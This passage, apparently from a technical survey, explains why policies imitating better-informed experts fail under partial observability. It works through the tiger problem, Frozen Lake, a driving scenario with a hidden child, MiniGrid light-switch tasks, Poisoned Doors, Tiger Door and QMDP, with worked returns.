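If listening carried no penalty and rewards weren't discounted, the expert would get 10 whether it listened first or opened at once, so any mixture of the two would be optimal. The copy would then listen as often as the expert does. With perfect hearing, the copy of an expert that listens first half the time would get an average reward of −17.5, and the expert would have to listen first at least 82% of the time for the copy's average reward to reach zero. An engineer can't count on this, since even a small penalty for listening or slight discounting makes opening at once strictly better for the expert.

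If an expert listens by accident 1% of the time, its copy does too, and the copy's average return rises from −45 to about −44.5. The copy can never look more often than the expert does in the state where the expert looks most.

Some kinds of noise help more than this. When Vuorio and colleagues infer rewards from demonstrations, they model the expert as choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the return from that action and α sets the amount of noise. This expert makes small mistakes much more often than large ones, and listening is a very small mistake when it already knows where the tiger is. With perfect hearing, the returns are 10 for the gold, 9 for listening first and −100 for the tiger. At α = 1, the expert listens 27% of the time and almost never opens the tiger's door. Its copy also listens 27% of the time and earns about −31. That is better than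 −45, but the copy still opens a door without listening in most runs, and it keeps listening 27% of the time after it has heard the answer.

An expert that knows more than the imitator, but not everything, still needs to listen. Suppose it gets a private hint about the tiger that is right 85% of the time, as good as one free listen. Its best plan is to listen until the hint and the sounds together give a lead of three, which earns 6.2 on average. A copy is then trained interactively, with a memory for sounds but without the hint. When the sounds alone give a lead of two, the expert would open if its hint agreed with them and keep listening if it didn't, so the copy opens 83% of the time. On average, the copy opens slightly too early and earns 4.1, compared with 5.2 for the best policy without a hint.

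With a hint that is right 99% of the time, the expert opens a door at once, because that earns 8.9 and listening first would earn only about 8.4. Its copy never listens either, and again earns −45. The argument therefore doesn't require a fully informed expert. An expert stops looking once the expected benefit of a look is smaller than the penalty for it, which can happen while the expert is still sometimes wrong. An expert that knew the tiger's first position but not its position after the reset would have to listen in the second round, and a copy could learn to listen then.

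The last exception matters most in practice. Many useful actions also reveal information, though the expert takes these actions for their main effect. If human pickers had to turn each fruit to snap its stem, the robot would learn to turn fruit too, and it would see the far side of each one before the stem snapped. The averaging theorem doesn't rule out an imitator using this information, provided its training covers such histories, but the imitator won't use it as well as it could. In the tiger problem, a copy trained on histories with one free sound would open the quieter door 85% of the time after hearing one. Its average return would be −18, compared with −6.5 for an agent that always opened that door.

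### Caution and probing

Control engineers faced the same problem when they tried to steer machines whose behaviour they didn't fully know. Feldbaum (1960) introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I*. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described controllers that combine trial actions, made to learn about the machine, with directive actions that bring it to the required state. Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, concluded that such a controller may need to adjust its actions for both *caution* (hedging against what may be true) and *probing* (acting to find out).

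The tiger problem shows the difference between caution and probing if the agent can also walk away for a payoff of 0. An uncertain agent that cannot listen should walk away, purely out of caution. If it can listen, it should probe by listening. The expert does neither, because it can always get the gold. The zero-probability argument therefore applies to walking away as well as to listening. A hedge is typically acceptable in every state but never the best action, so an expert that sees the state has no reason to choose it.

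The same action can be a hedge or a probe. Kaelbling and colleagues consider an agent with one step left, which can open a door or listen but can't walk away. Unless it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, it should listen, even though it can never use what it hears. Listening is a hedge here because its reward is −1, while opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. With more steps left, the agent can use what it hears, so listening is a probe.

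Probing also needs planning, because two observations can be useful even when the first alone is not. If the agent can walk away, one sound at 85% accuracy has no value, because opening a door would still have an expected reward of −6.5 and the agent would walk away whatever it heard. Two sounds agree 74.5% of the time, and opening then has an expected reward of 6.7, so listening twice adds about 5.0 in expected reward, against a listening penalty of 2. An agent that considered only the benefit of the next sound would never start listening.

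Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information in the Control of Uncertain Systems*, derived separate terms for caution and probing and tried several controllers on a small example. A quantity x starts at 0 and changes over two steps according to

x_next = 0.7x + bu + 3.5 + noise

The controller chooses the input u and tries to keep x near zero without using large inputs. It doesn't know b, the strength and direction of its own effect. On the last step there is nothing left to learn for, and the best input is

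u = −b̂(0.7x + 3.5) / (r + b̂² + σ²)

where b̂ is the current estimate of b, σ² is the variance of that estimate, and r is the price of large inputs. The σ² in the denominator is caution. With b̂ = −0.5, σ² = 0.5 and r = 0.2, it cuts the input to less than half of what a controller that trusted its estimate would use.

With those starting values, a controller that treated its estimate as exact began with an input of 5.30 and had an average cost of 17.2. The best first input was 2.46, which gave an average cost of 12.5. A controller that allowed for uncertainty in its estimate, but did not plan to learn, began with 2.69 and had almost the same average cost as the best. Any sizeable input shows how strong b is, so this controller learned about b without planning to. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this accidental learning.

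They then changed the initial estimate of b to zero, so that an input was as likely to push x the wrong way as the right way. The hedging controller now applied no input, learned nothing about b, and had an average cost of 24.10. The best first input, 1.67, reduced the cost to 17.60. In the other six cases they tried, caution mattered more than probing, which became essential only when a controller that wasn't trying to learn would have applied no input.

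An expert that knew b would always push in the right direction, so reversing the sign of b would reverse its input. With the estimate at zero, both signs are equally likely and the expert's inputs average out to zero. A copy trained with squared error would therefore apply no input on either step and incur the full 24.10. Its inaction would result only from this averaging, not from caution. A copy trained with cross-entropy would apply one of the expert's inputs at random, so half the time it would push the wrong way with the full force of an expert that was sure of the direction. The push would reveal something about b, but its size would not account for the risk or for how much there was to learn.

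## Crossing ground with a hidden hazard

The fruit-picking robot brings in some underripe fruit because it copies pickers who can feel what its cameras can't show. When the hidden state is a hazard, the same kind of copying can destroy the robot. Warrington and colleagues built a small task called Frozen Lake to show this, in which an agent has to cross a lake with one patch of weak ice. It can walk straight across or take a longer, safer route around the edge. The expert's input is a list of numbers that includes the position of the weak ice. The imitator gets an aerial picture that shows its own position and the goal, but not the weak ice.

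### Frozen Lake

The lake is a five-by-five grid. The weak ice is in one of the nine interior squares, chosen at random, and the 16 squares around the edge are always safe. Each step has a reward of −2, reaching the goal brings +20, and stepping on the weak ice brings −100. The expert earns 10.66 on average. Its imitator, trained interactively with DAgger, averages −26.6. An agent that can't see the weak ice does best by walking around the edge, which earns 4.

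Warrington and colleagues report these returns without the arithmetic, but we can reconstruct them. Suppose the start and the goal face each other across the middle of the lake. The direct route takes four steps and passes over three of the nine interior squares, so the weak ice lies on it one time in three. A safe direct crossing earns 20 − 8 = 12. When the ice is in the way, the expert steps around it, which takes two extra steps and leaves a return of 8. An agent that walks straight on regardless falls through on its first, second or third step, for an average return of −104. The route around the edge takes eight steps. This gives

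expert: 2/3 × 12 + 1/3 × 8 ≈ 10.7

imitator: 2/3 × 12 + 1/3 × (−104) ≈ −26.7

around the edge: 20 − 16 = 4

All three results match the reported returns to within rounding. The expert's return is 37 points higher than its copy's. Fewer than 7 of those points come from not seeing the weak ice, and more than 30 come from copying the expert.

In the demonstrations, the expert walks over the lake every time and never falls through, because it can see the weak patch in the ice. It never walks around the edge, because avoiding a single weak patch never requires such a long detour. The copy takes the same kind of route without knowing where the weak patch is, and it falls through a third of the time.

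The demonstrations also don't show how bad it is to fall through. If the penalty were 1,000 instead of 100, the expert would take the same routes and still earn 10.7. The copy would behave as before, but its average return would fall to about −327. It would also cross whether or not the danger was rare enough to justify crossing. In the reconstructed layout, walking straight across is better than walking around the edge only if the chance of meeting weak ice on the way is below 8/116, or about 7%. If the lake had a weak patch on only one day in five, the chance would be just under that limit and crossing would be the right choice.

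The reported −26.6 fits a copy that always walks straight ahead, the expert's most common action. A copy that sampled its actions from the averaged policy would do slightly worse, with an average return of about −30 at best on the reconstructed layout. The expert sometimes steps sideways to avoid the ice, so this copy would also step sideways at times, but at places unrelated to where the ice is. Its return would be lower because these sidesteps use up time and often take it over additional interior squares.

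The difficulty of the task doesn't explain the imitator's failure. Warrington and colleagues trained another agent by reinforcement learning on a list of 25 numbers that gave only its position. This agent had no more information about the ice than the imitator, yet it quickly learned to walk around the edge. Reinforcement learning from the pictures didn't find a good policy within the training budget, and such failures are the usual reason for bringing in an expert. Imitation from the same pictures converged almost immediately, but to the wrong policy.

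### A child behind a parked truck

Walking around the lake is caution in the control engineers' sense, and it doesn't require the agent to find anything out. On a road, a driver often sees the hazard, but may see it too late. Warrington and colleagues set up such a case in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car passes a parked truck, and a child may run out from behind it. The child is present in half of the trials and runs at a speed that varies from trial to trial.

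The expert's input is six numbers that fully describe the situation, including the child. The researchers programmed the expert by hand to drive at the speed limit if there is no child, and to slow down as it approaches the truck if there is one. The imitator has only greyscale images from a front camera, which look the same in both cases until the child comes out. According to Warrington and colleagues, the expert's average behaviour before that point is to accelerate, so the imitator accelerates too. It starts to brake once it can see the child, which is too late to be sure of stopping.

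The researchers compared four baselines, each with ten random seeds. Two learners copied the expert and two used reinforcement learning, and in each pair one had the full state and the other had only the camera. The paper shows the results as learning curves:

| Training method | Learner's input | Reward | Collisions with the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Full state | Near the best possible, reached quickly | Low |
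| Imitation | Camera | Learns quickly, then levels off below the best | High |
| Reinforcement learning | Full state | Good, reached quickly | Low |
| Reinforcement learning | Camera | Low and variable | High |

The two imitation learners had the same expert, but only the one with the camera often hit the child. Images are harder to learn from than six numbers, which might have caused some of the collisions. But a fifth learner used the same camera and avoided collisions, so the images contain enough information to drive past the truck safely. Its training method, described in a later section, adjusts the expert as the copy learns.

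The collision rate is a better measure here than the reward. At each step, the car earns between 0 and 1 depending on how it steers and accelerates towards the next point on its route. A collision carries no separate penalty, so a car that hits the child loses only the reward it would have earned in the rest of the trial.

Unlike turning a fruit, slowing down appears in some of the expert's demonstrations, so the copy has examples of it. However, the copy's speed as it reaches the truck depends on how often a child was present in training, when it should depend on how much room the car needs to stop. Suppose the expert drives at 50 km/h when the road is clear and at 20 km/h when a child is present, and the copy learns these speeds by minimizing squared error. The copy then approaches the truck at 35 km/h if a child was present in half of the training trials, and at 47 km/h if a child was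 present in one in ten.

Suppose the child appears 8 metres ahead and the car brakes at once, losing 7 metres per second of speed each second. The car stops in just under 7 metres if it was travelling at 35 km/h. At 47 km/h it would need about 12 metres, so it hits the child at about 28 km/h. The first copy is safe only because the engineers happened to put a child in half of the trials. On real roads, children run out from behind far fewer than one parked truck in ten, so the average speed would be close to 50 km/h.

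The camera will show the child at any speed, but at 50 km/h the car can no longer brake in time to avoid a collision. Slowing to 35 km/h makes the sighting useful because the car can then stop. The expert already knows whether a child is there before it reaches the truck, so it gains nothing by slowing down on a clear road.

### Fog, and experts that see too much

*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with weather. A car learns from recordings of another car that drove in clear conditions, then has to drive in fog. The recorded car could see far ahead, so it drove fast and smoothly. A car in fog should slow down and be ready to react, but the recordings never show this, so the imitator doesn't learn it. Even in good weather, a human driver may have information that the imitator lacks. For example, the driver may react to a horn that a car without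 microphones can't detect.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in a large driving system. They started from a widely used rule-based expert for CARLA. This expert reacts to road users that the student's sensors can't detect, and it uses exact speeds and accelerations to pass other vehicles with very small margins. The researchers made it ignore road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. They also made it more careful, so that it brakes near visible hazards even when it doesn't predict a collision, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when it turns across a junction.

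They then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each expert. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. On 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, the student's average score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On 220 routes of about 150 metres, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. The results probably differ between the two benchmarks partly because a longer route gives a student more chances to commit infractions, and their penalties multiply. The expert's own performance stayed the same, so the students did better because the new demonstrations were easier to copy.

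Nguyen and colleagues report only the combined effect of the two changes, not how much each one contributed. The hidden-child scenario suggests that an expert needs both. If an expert couldn't see the child but still drove past the truck at the speed limit, it would hit the child, and so would a perfect copy. Taking away the expert's extra information helps only if the expert then adapts its driving to what it can see.

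### Lava, walls and a light switch

Weihs and colleagues trained imitators on visible hazards, and then on the same hazards in the dark, using a collection of small grid worlds called MiniGrid. In lava crossing, the agent starts in the top-left corner of a 25 × 25 grid and has to reach the bottom-right corner. Ten rivers of lava run across the grid, with at least one way through. Stepping into lava ends the run. Wall crossing has the same layout with walls in place of lava, and bumping into a wall only wastes time.

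The expert follows the shortest path on the full map. The imitator sees an area of 7 × 7 squares and has a network with memory. An agent scores 1 minus the fraction of the allowed steps it used if it reaches the goal, and 0 otherwise. On the 25 × 25 grid, the limit is 2,500 steps and a direct route takes about 50, so a good run scores about 0.98. An average of 0.88 therefore means the agent reaches the goal in roughly nine runs out of ten.

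In the switch versions, the grid is dark, so the agent's view is blank. The agent has one extra action, which turns on the lights. In the "once switch" version, the lights stay on for the rest of the run. In the "faulty switch" version, they stay on for a single step, and the agent has to press the switch again to see more. The lights reveal only the part of the map inside the same 7 × 7 view that the agent always has in the plain version.

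The table shows the scores after a million training steps. Each is the expected score of the best of ten randomly chosen training settings.

| Task | Grid and obstacles | Reinforcement learning | Imitation with DAgger | Imitation on the expert's own runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, plain | 25 × 25, 10 rivers | 0 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Lava, once switch | 15 × 15, 7 rivers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lava, faulty switch | 9 × 9, 4 rivers | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
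| Walls, plain | 25 × 25, 10 walls | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Walls, once switch | 25 × 25, 10 walls | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Walls, faulty switch | 15 × 15, 7 walls | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The best imitation score on lava crossing falls from 0.88 to 0 when the agent has to turn on the lights itself, even though the researchers made the dark grid smaller to offset the added difficulty. The two wall tasks give a cleaner comparison because they have the same grid and number of walls, and the score still falls from 0.96 to 0.11.

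Pressing the switch would lower the agent's score by only about 0.001, because the 15 × 15 grid allows 900 steps. The agent would then face the plain task on a smaller grid with fewer rivers. Nearly all of the lost score therefore comes from copying the expert. The agent's network can also learn the task, since Weihs and colleagues' method, which combines imitation with learning from reward, reached 0.80 on the lava version with the same network and number of steps.

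The expert plans on the full map, so it takes the same path whether the lights are on or off. It never presses the switch, and its runs pair blank views with perfect moves. A copy trained on these runs learns to move in the dark. Because the blank view never changes, the network can use its memory for little more than counting steps, so at best the copy reproduces the expert's average move at each step over all the maps. It has to cross all seven rivers to reach the far corner, and even with a 50% chance at each, it would succeed in only one run in 128. In the wall task it can survive its mistakes, so it sometimes reaches the goal by chance.

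DAgger doesn't solve this, although its learner gets some practice with the lights on. An untrained learner acts more or less at random, so it sometimes presses the switch, and the expert then labels what it does in the light. But in the dark, the expert's label is still always a move rather than pressing the switch. As training continues, the learner becomes less likely to press the switch, so it gets less practice in the light.

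The plain crossings are different because the imitator can see the next square before it moves, so it can learn to turn away from lava when the expert does. The expert still knows more, since its map shows gaps in the rivers that are too far away for the imitator to see. When the expert heads for such a gap, the imitator has to guess the direction, and a wrong guess typically wastes a few of its 2,500 steps. The imitator never sees the weak ice in Frozen Lake, and it sees the child too late for a car at the expert's speed to avoid. In the switch versions, the lava comes into view only after an action that the expert never takes.

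On the plain crossings, copies trained on the expert's own runs scored 0.88 and 0.96, while those trained with DAgger, which usually corrects the weaknesses of cloning, scored only 0.14 and 0.31. This is probably because a beginner soon steps into lava or gets stuck behind a wall, so most of the expert's labels are for squares near the start, whereas the expert's own runs cover the whole route. More training might narrow this difference on the plain crossings, but it wouldn't help with the switch.

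An expert with only the imitator's view of the dark grid would press the switch before crossing, and its imitator could learn to do the same. Grislain and colleagues tested this idea in a 13 × 13 maze with a hidden goal instead of a hidden hazard. The imitator could see the goal only from nearby. Imitators that cloned an expert with full sight of the goal didn't learn to search for it, and their returns stayed below the best possible for their limited view. When the expert had the same limited view, its demonstrations included the search, and the imitators quickly reached that best return.

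## Choosing between doors

A car that slows down beside a parked truck is less likely to hit a child it can't see, and its camera has more time to detect the child. Two small tasks with doors separate these benefits. Poisoned Doors gives the agent a safe option but no way to gather information, while Tiger Door lets it find out what it needs to know but has no safe door.

### Poisoned Doors

In Weihs and colleagues' Poisoned Doors task, an agent may choose one of N doors. The first door has a combination lock whose code is the same in every episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the code correctly and 0 for getting it wrong. The other doors have no lock. One of them, picked at random in each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The expert knows which door gives 2 and opens it immediately.

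The imitator can't tell the unlocked doors apart, so its averaged policy opens each of them with probability 1/(N − 1) and never touches the locked one. One unlocked door pays 2 and the other N − 2 pay −2, so the expected return is

2 × 1/(N − 1) − 2 × (N − 2)/(N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1)

The copy averages 0 points with three doors, −2/3 with four and −1.6 with eleven, and its average approaches −2 as the number of doors grows. An agent that knows the code earns 1 point from the locked door however many other doors there are. With four doors, the copy averages 2.67 points less than the expert. It loses 1 point because it can't see which door is good and 1.67 because it copies the expert.

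The locked door is a hedge, like the walk around the frozen lake. It is the second-best choice no matter where the good door is, so the expert never opens it. An agent that would otherwise take the locked door would gain 1 point from knowing where the good door is, but no action reveals this before it chooses. Opening a door shows what was behind it but ends the episode, and the good door may be somewhere else in the next one. The imitator therefore fails here even though it had no way to gather information first.

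### Starting from a copied policy

Engineers often train a policy by imitation and then continue with reinforcement learning, so that the agent doesn't have to find its first successes by chance. Weihs and colleagues argue that in Poisoned Doors this is worse than starting from scratch. The agent has to unlearn the copied policy and then find the code by chance, which they call "a practical impossibility" when the code is long.

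A short calculation shows why the unlearning is slow. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each door and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. The gradient of the expected return with respect to the score of door a is

π(a) [Q(a) − J]

where π(a) is the probability of choosing that door, Q(a) is the expected return from it, and J is the policy's average return. The size of the change is proportional to how often the agent already chooses the door. With four doors, an untrained agent chooses the locked one a quarter of the time. It almost always enters a wrong code, so Q is about 0 while J is −0.5, and the gradient is 0.125. If imitation has reduced the probability of choosing the locked door to 1 in 1,000, the gradient is about 0.0007, nearly 190 times smaller.

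Unlearning the copied policy only brings the return up to 0, because the agent still doesn't know the code. In the experiment, the code had ten digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there were 59,049 possible codes. Every wrong code earns the same reward, so the agent can't tell from it which digits are right. Weihs and colleagues trained each agent for 300,000 steps. If every attempt at the lock takes the full 11 steps, an agent can make at most about 27,000 attempts, and only by choosing the locked door every time.

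They compared 15 training methods on the version with four doors:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 |
| Imitation only (four variants) | −0.62 to −0.59 |
| Imitation and reward together, with fixed weights (two variants) | −0.64 and −0.59 |
| Imitation first, then reward (three variants) | −0.50, −0.45 and −0.17 |
| Adaptive weighting of imitation and reward | 1 |
| Imitation first, then adaptive weighting (two variants) | −0.13 and −0.10 |

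The researchers ran 50 training runs for each method, 750 in all, with randomly drawn settings. The learning rate ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5, the first stage of a two-stage method took between 10% and 90% of the training steps, and the random seed varied. As in the lava and wall crossings, a method's score is the expected best of ten runs. Taking the best of ten noisy results raises the score a little, which probably explains why imitation scored −0.59 when the formula gives −0.67.

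Agents trained on reward alone scored 0, as we would expect if they had learned to avoid the unlocked doors but hadn't found the code. The methods that combined imitation and reward in a fixed way all scored lower. The best of them scored −0.17, which suggests that the agents had only partly unlearned the copied policy by the end of training.

Weihs and colleagues' adaptive weighting method, ADVISOR, trains a second policy purely by imitation and measures how far it is from the expert in each situation. The main policy's training loss gives imitation a weight of e^(−αd) and reward the rest, where d is the KL divergence from the expert to the second policy and α is a setting. At the choice of door, the best imitation policy splits its probability evenly between three doors, so d = log 3 and the weight on imitation is 3^(−α). That is about 1% at α = 4, the smallest value the researchers tried.

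Once the agent has chosen the locked door, the expert's label is presumably the next digit of the code, since the expert can label any situation. The code is the same in every episode, so the second policy can learn it perfectly, and the weight on imitation rises towards 1. The agent can then learn which door to choose from the reward and learn the code from the expert. Another of the 15 results supports this explanation. When the adaptive method had only recorded demonstrations, which never include the code, it scored 0, the same as reward alone.

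The score of 1 is the expected best of ten runs, so it can round to 1.00 even if many of the 50 runs failed. If the failed runs scored about 0, at least 19 must have learned the code. But the same method scored below zero when it started from a copied policy. This is the clearest evidence for Weihs and colleagues' argument, because it shows that a bad start can cause even a method that solves the task from scratch to fail.

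The light-switch version of lava crossing shows the same pattern. Adaptive weighting reached 0.80 from scratch but scored 0 when training began with either kind of imitation. The missing behaviour is a single press of a switch, which is much easier to find by chance than a ten-digit code. But the press brings no reward until the agent has crossed the whole grid, so an agent that has learned to walk in the dark is unlikely to discover that pressing the switch helps.

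Starting from a copied policy often works well in other tasks. Further training on reward raised the best imitation score on the plain lava crossing from 0.88 to 0.94, and in the two-dimensional lighthouse it greatly reduced the harm from a teacher that saw too far. The lighthouse copy already moves in every direction it needs to, so reinforcement learning only has to change the timing of those moves. A copied policy is a bad starting point when it has almost stopped taking the action that matters, especially if that action leads to reward only as part of a long sequence.

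### Tiger Door

Warrington and colleagues' Tiger Door is a maze on a five-by-five grid. The goal is in one of two places and a hazard is in the other, and they swap at random between episodes. As in Frozen Lake, the rewards are −2 for each step, 20 for the goal and −100 for the hazard. The expert's input includes both positions, but the imitator gets a picture of the maze that shows neither until the agent detours to a button.

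The expert earns 6, its imitator earns −54, and the best policy for an agent with only the picture earns 2. Warrington and colleagues don't show the arithmetic, but a walk of seven steps to either place reproduces all three returns, if the detour to the button adds two steps:

expert: 20 − 14 = 6

imitator: 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × (−100 − 14) = −54

button first: 20 − 18 = 2

This reconstruction matches the returns that the paper reports for a simpler version of the task. In that version, the expert reaches the goal in one step, so it should earn 20 − 2 = 18, and an imitator that guesses should average (18 − 102)/2 = −42.

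According to *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023), the imitator in the maze never goes to the button. It follows the expert's route to the fork where the paths to the two possible goal locations separate, then turns each way with equal probability, so it reaches the goal half the time.

The imitator's return is 60 points lower than the expert's. Pressing the button would avoid every wrong turn and use only 4 points in extra steps. The imitator loses the other 56 points because it copies the expert. The same imbalance appeared in the tiger-and-treasure problem, where the imitator opened a door without listening.

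On the reconstructed figures, pressing the button is worthwhile unless the agent is at least 97% sure where the goal is. Suppose the goal is on the left in 90% of episodes. Pressing the button first earns 2, while always turning left earns −6. The copy would turn left 90% of the time and earn −15.6.

Warrington and colleagues also trained an agent by reinforcement learning on a short list of numbers, which gave it no more information than the imitator had. As in Frozen Lake, this agent quickly reached the best return. In this task the list included the positions of the goal and the hazard, but those entries stayed at zero until the agent pressed the button.

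If the button were on the route to the fork, the copy would press it on the way, just as the fruit-picking robot would turn fruit if the pickers had to turn it to snap the stem. The copy would then see the goal before the fork and earn 6, as much as the expert. The button is a two-step detour, or one square, off the route, so moving it by one square could raise the copy's return from −54 to 6 without changing what the expert knows or earns.

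### A safe choice or a look

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, make a similar comparison with two even smaller tasks. The first is the tiger problem with milder rewards: 1 for the correct door, 0 for the wrong one and −0.1 for listening. The copy earns 0.5, while an agent that listens first earns 0.9. In the second, the agent can't listen, and the correct door gives a reward of 2 if it is the left one and 1 if it is the right one. The copy again opens each door half the time and earns 0.75, but an agent that always opens the left door earns 1.

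The table splits the expert's lead over its copy into the two parts used earlier, with Poisoned Doors at four doors.

| Task | What the best policy does | Expert | Best policy | Copy | Lost by not seeing | Lost by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | Takes the safe door | 2 | 1 | −0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Tiger Door | Presses the button | 6 | 2 | −54 | 4 | 56 |
| Li and colleagues, with listening | Listens | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
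| Li and colleagues, without listening | Always opens the left door | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last task, as in the lighthouse, the copy has learned the action it needs but uses it badly. It doesn't open the left door often enough, because the expert opens that door in only half of the episodes.

Gathering information also takes more planning than making a safe choice. To choose the locked door in Poisoned Doors, the agent needs to know only the code and each door's average reward. In Tiger Door, pressing the button is useful only if the agent then turns towards the goal it has just seen, so it has to plan both steps together. An agent that pressed the button and then turned at random would average −58, which is 4 points worse than guessing straight away.

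But a copied policy fails at both for the same reason. According to Li and colleagues, turning rewards into action labels loses information. A label identifies the best action in one state, but not how much better it is than the others or how bad a mistake would be. For an agent that can't see the hidden state, the locked door and the button are both better than guessing, but neither is ever the expert's best action, so neither appears as a label.

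In the original Poisoned Doors task, the agent's best policy is to play safe and open the locked door. If the good door had a reward of 10 instead of 2, guessing among the three unlocked doors would be better, with an average return of 2. If instead the agent could look through a peephole that revealed the good door for a penalty of 0.5, the best policy would be to look first, for a return of 1.5. The expert's labels are the same in all three versions, so an imitator trained only on those labels cannot learn which policy it needs.

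## Averaging the expert's values instead of its actions

A computer planner usually has the values that its action labels leave out, because it compares the returns it can expect from different actions. Write Q(s,a) for the return of a fully informed agent that takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. An imitator that knew these values could average them over its belief b and take the action with the highest average:

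argmax_a Σ_s b(s) Q(s,a)

This rule is *QMDP*, a shortcut that Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a simpler model in which the agent always sees the state. Computing Q requires solving only the MDP, which Spaan notes is much easier than solving a POMDP. Unlike the averaged policy of the earlier sections, which mixes the expert's choices, QMDP averages the expert's values and then chooses an action, so a small chance of disaster can outweigh a likely gain.

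The expert's labels were identical in the three versions of Poisoned Doors, but the values differ. With values from a planner that knows the code, a QMDP agent takes the locked door in the original task and guesses when the good door pays 10. When there is a peephole, looking through it has a value of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent looks. It makes the best choice in all three versions, and in the last one it even seems to gather information.

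### A value that ignores what the agent learns

The choice to look is correct only by luck. Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then acting with full sight of the state. Averaging Q over the belief therefore describes an agent that chooses one action without seeing the state and then sees it for the rest of the task. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes the method as assuming that all partial observability disappears "after a single step". The method assumes this for every action, whether or not the action reveals anything.

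Take any action that leaves the world unchanged and carries a penalty c. Its average value is

Σ_s b(s) [−c + γV(s)] = −c + γV_perfect

where V(s) is again the expert's expected return and V_perfect is its average over the belief. The accuracy of the look appears nowhere in the formula. A perfect look, a poor look and a pause all get the same credit, and only their penalties distinguish them.

In the tiger-and-treasure problem with perfect hearing, listening has an average value of −1 + 10 = 9, and opening either door has an average value of −45. A QMDP agent therefore listens, hears where the tiger is and earns 9, which is the best possible. If we add a pause with a penalty of 0.5, its average value is −0.5 + 10 = 9.5, so the agent pauses instead. Pausing gives it no information, so it faces the same choice again and pauses for ever.

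The same fault appears when hearing is noisy, even without an extra action. A QMDP agent still values listening at 9, so it listens until opening a door is worth more than that, which requires being 99.1% sure where the tiger is. At 85% accuracy, it must hear the tiger three more times on one side than on the other, which happens to be the best lead for a single round. At 65% accuracy, it waits for a lead of eight and averages −17.1, whereas the best lead is four, which averages −9.8. If its hearing were pure noise, it would never become sure enough to open a door and would keep listening forever.

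A QMDP agent can't prefer an action because of what it reveals, but it may still take an informative action for other reasons. The tiger problem shows that Spaan's statement that QMDP policies "will not take informative actions" is too strong if it means that such an agent never listens. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) says more precisely that the approximation doesn't account for how future observations might refine the agent's knowledge and improve its decisions.

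### Putting off the choice

In Tiger Door, a QMDP agent never goes to the button. On the way to the fork, the expert's route is the same whichever side the goal is on, so following it loses nothing. The detour to the button adds two steps and so loses 4 points, wherever the goal is. At the fork, a step to the left is correct half the time and otherwise the agent has to undo it, so the average loss is 2 points, which is still less than the loss from going to the button.

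The agent doesn't reach the goal either. The last step into either of the two places where the goal could be has an average value of −42, so the agent turns back and moves around near the fork forever, always assuming it will see the goal after one more step. It avoids the hazard but loses 2 points with each step. After 27 steps it has lost 54 points, which equals the average loss of the imitator that guesses.

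QMDP fails on the Frozen Lake layout reconstructed earlier, even though the task calls only for caution. Stepping straight onto the lake has an average value of −1.6, because one time in nine the first square is the weak one. Stepping sideways along the edge has a value of 8, since an agent that could see the ice from there would lose only two steps. But from that neighbouring square, continuing around the edge is worth 6 and going back to the start is worth 8.7. The agent therefore moves back and forth between these two squares forever, without falling through the ice or crossing the lake.

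In Poisoned Doors the agent has to commit at once, because choosing the locked door takes one action. Walking around the lake takes eight, and at each of them the QMDP agent compares the long way round with a short cut it expects to be able to see in a moment. Averaging values protects the agent from a disaster on the next step, but the agent may keep putting off a hedge that takes many steps if each delay loses it little.

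An even simpler shortcut is to act as if the most likely state were the true one. According to *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020), this can leave the agent with a belief that never changes. QMDP uses the whole belief, but the paper notes that it still doesn't favour actions that gain information.

### Hindsight optimisation

Planning researchers know the same idea as *hindsight optimisation*. An agent that can't see the state needs one policy that does well on average over all the states it might be in. The best achievable return is

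max_π E_s [ return of π in s ]

Hindsight optimisation swaps the two operations:

E_s [ max_π return of π in s ]

The second expression allows a different policy for each state, so it can never be lower than the first. It is V_perfect from above, applied to a whole task instead of a single choice. Hauskrecht describes this average of fully informed values as perhaps the simplest approximation for a POMDP. QMDP makes the agent commit to one action before the swap, so its estimate can be closer to the true value, though it is still never too low. At the start of Tiger Door, both estimates are 6 and the best possible return is 2.

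*Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) applies the idea to planning problems in which actions have random outcomes. Here the hidden state is the list of future outcomes. The planner samples several such lists, solves each as a deterministic problem, and averages the results. The method beat a number of probabilistic planners on many problems, but the paper also gives examples where it fails.

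Averaging the expert's values can work well when information arrives regardless of what the agent does. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot and the robot helps without knowing the person's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) uses QMDP for this and acknowledges that the method never explicitly gathers information. But the person gives input constantly, and each input is evidence about the goal. An earlier version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), adds that a robot that kept asking people what they wanted would probably frustrate them.

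### Imitating a clairvoyant planner

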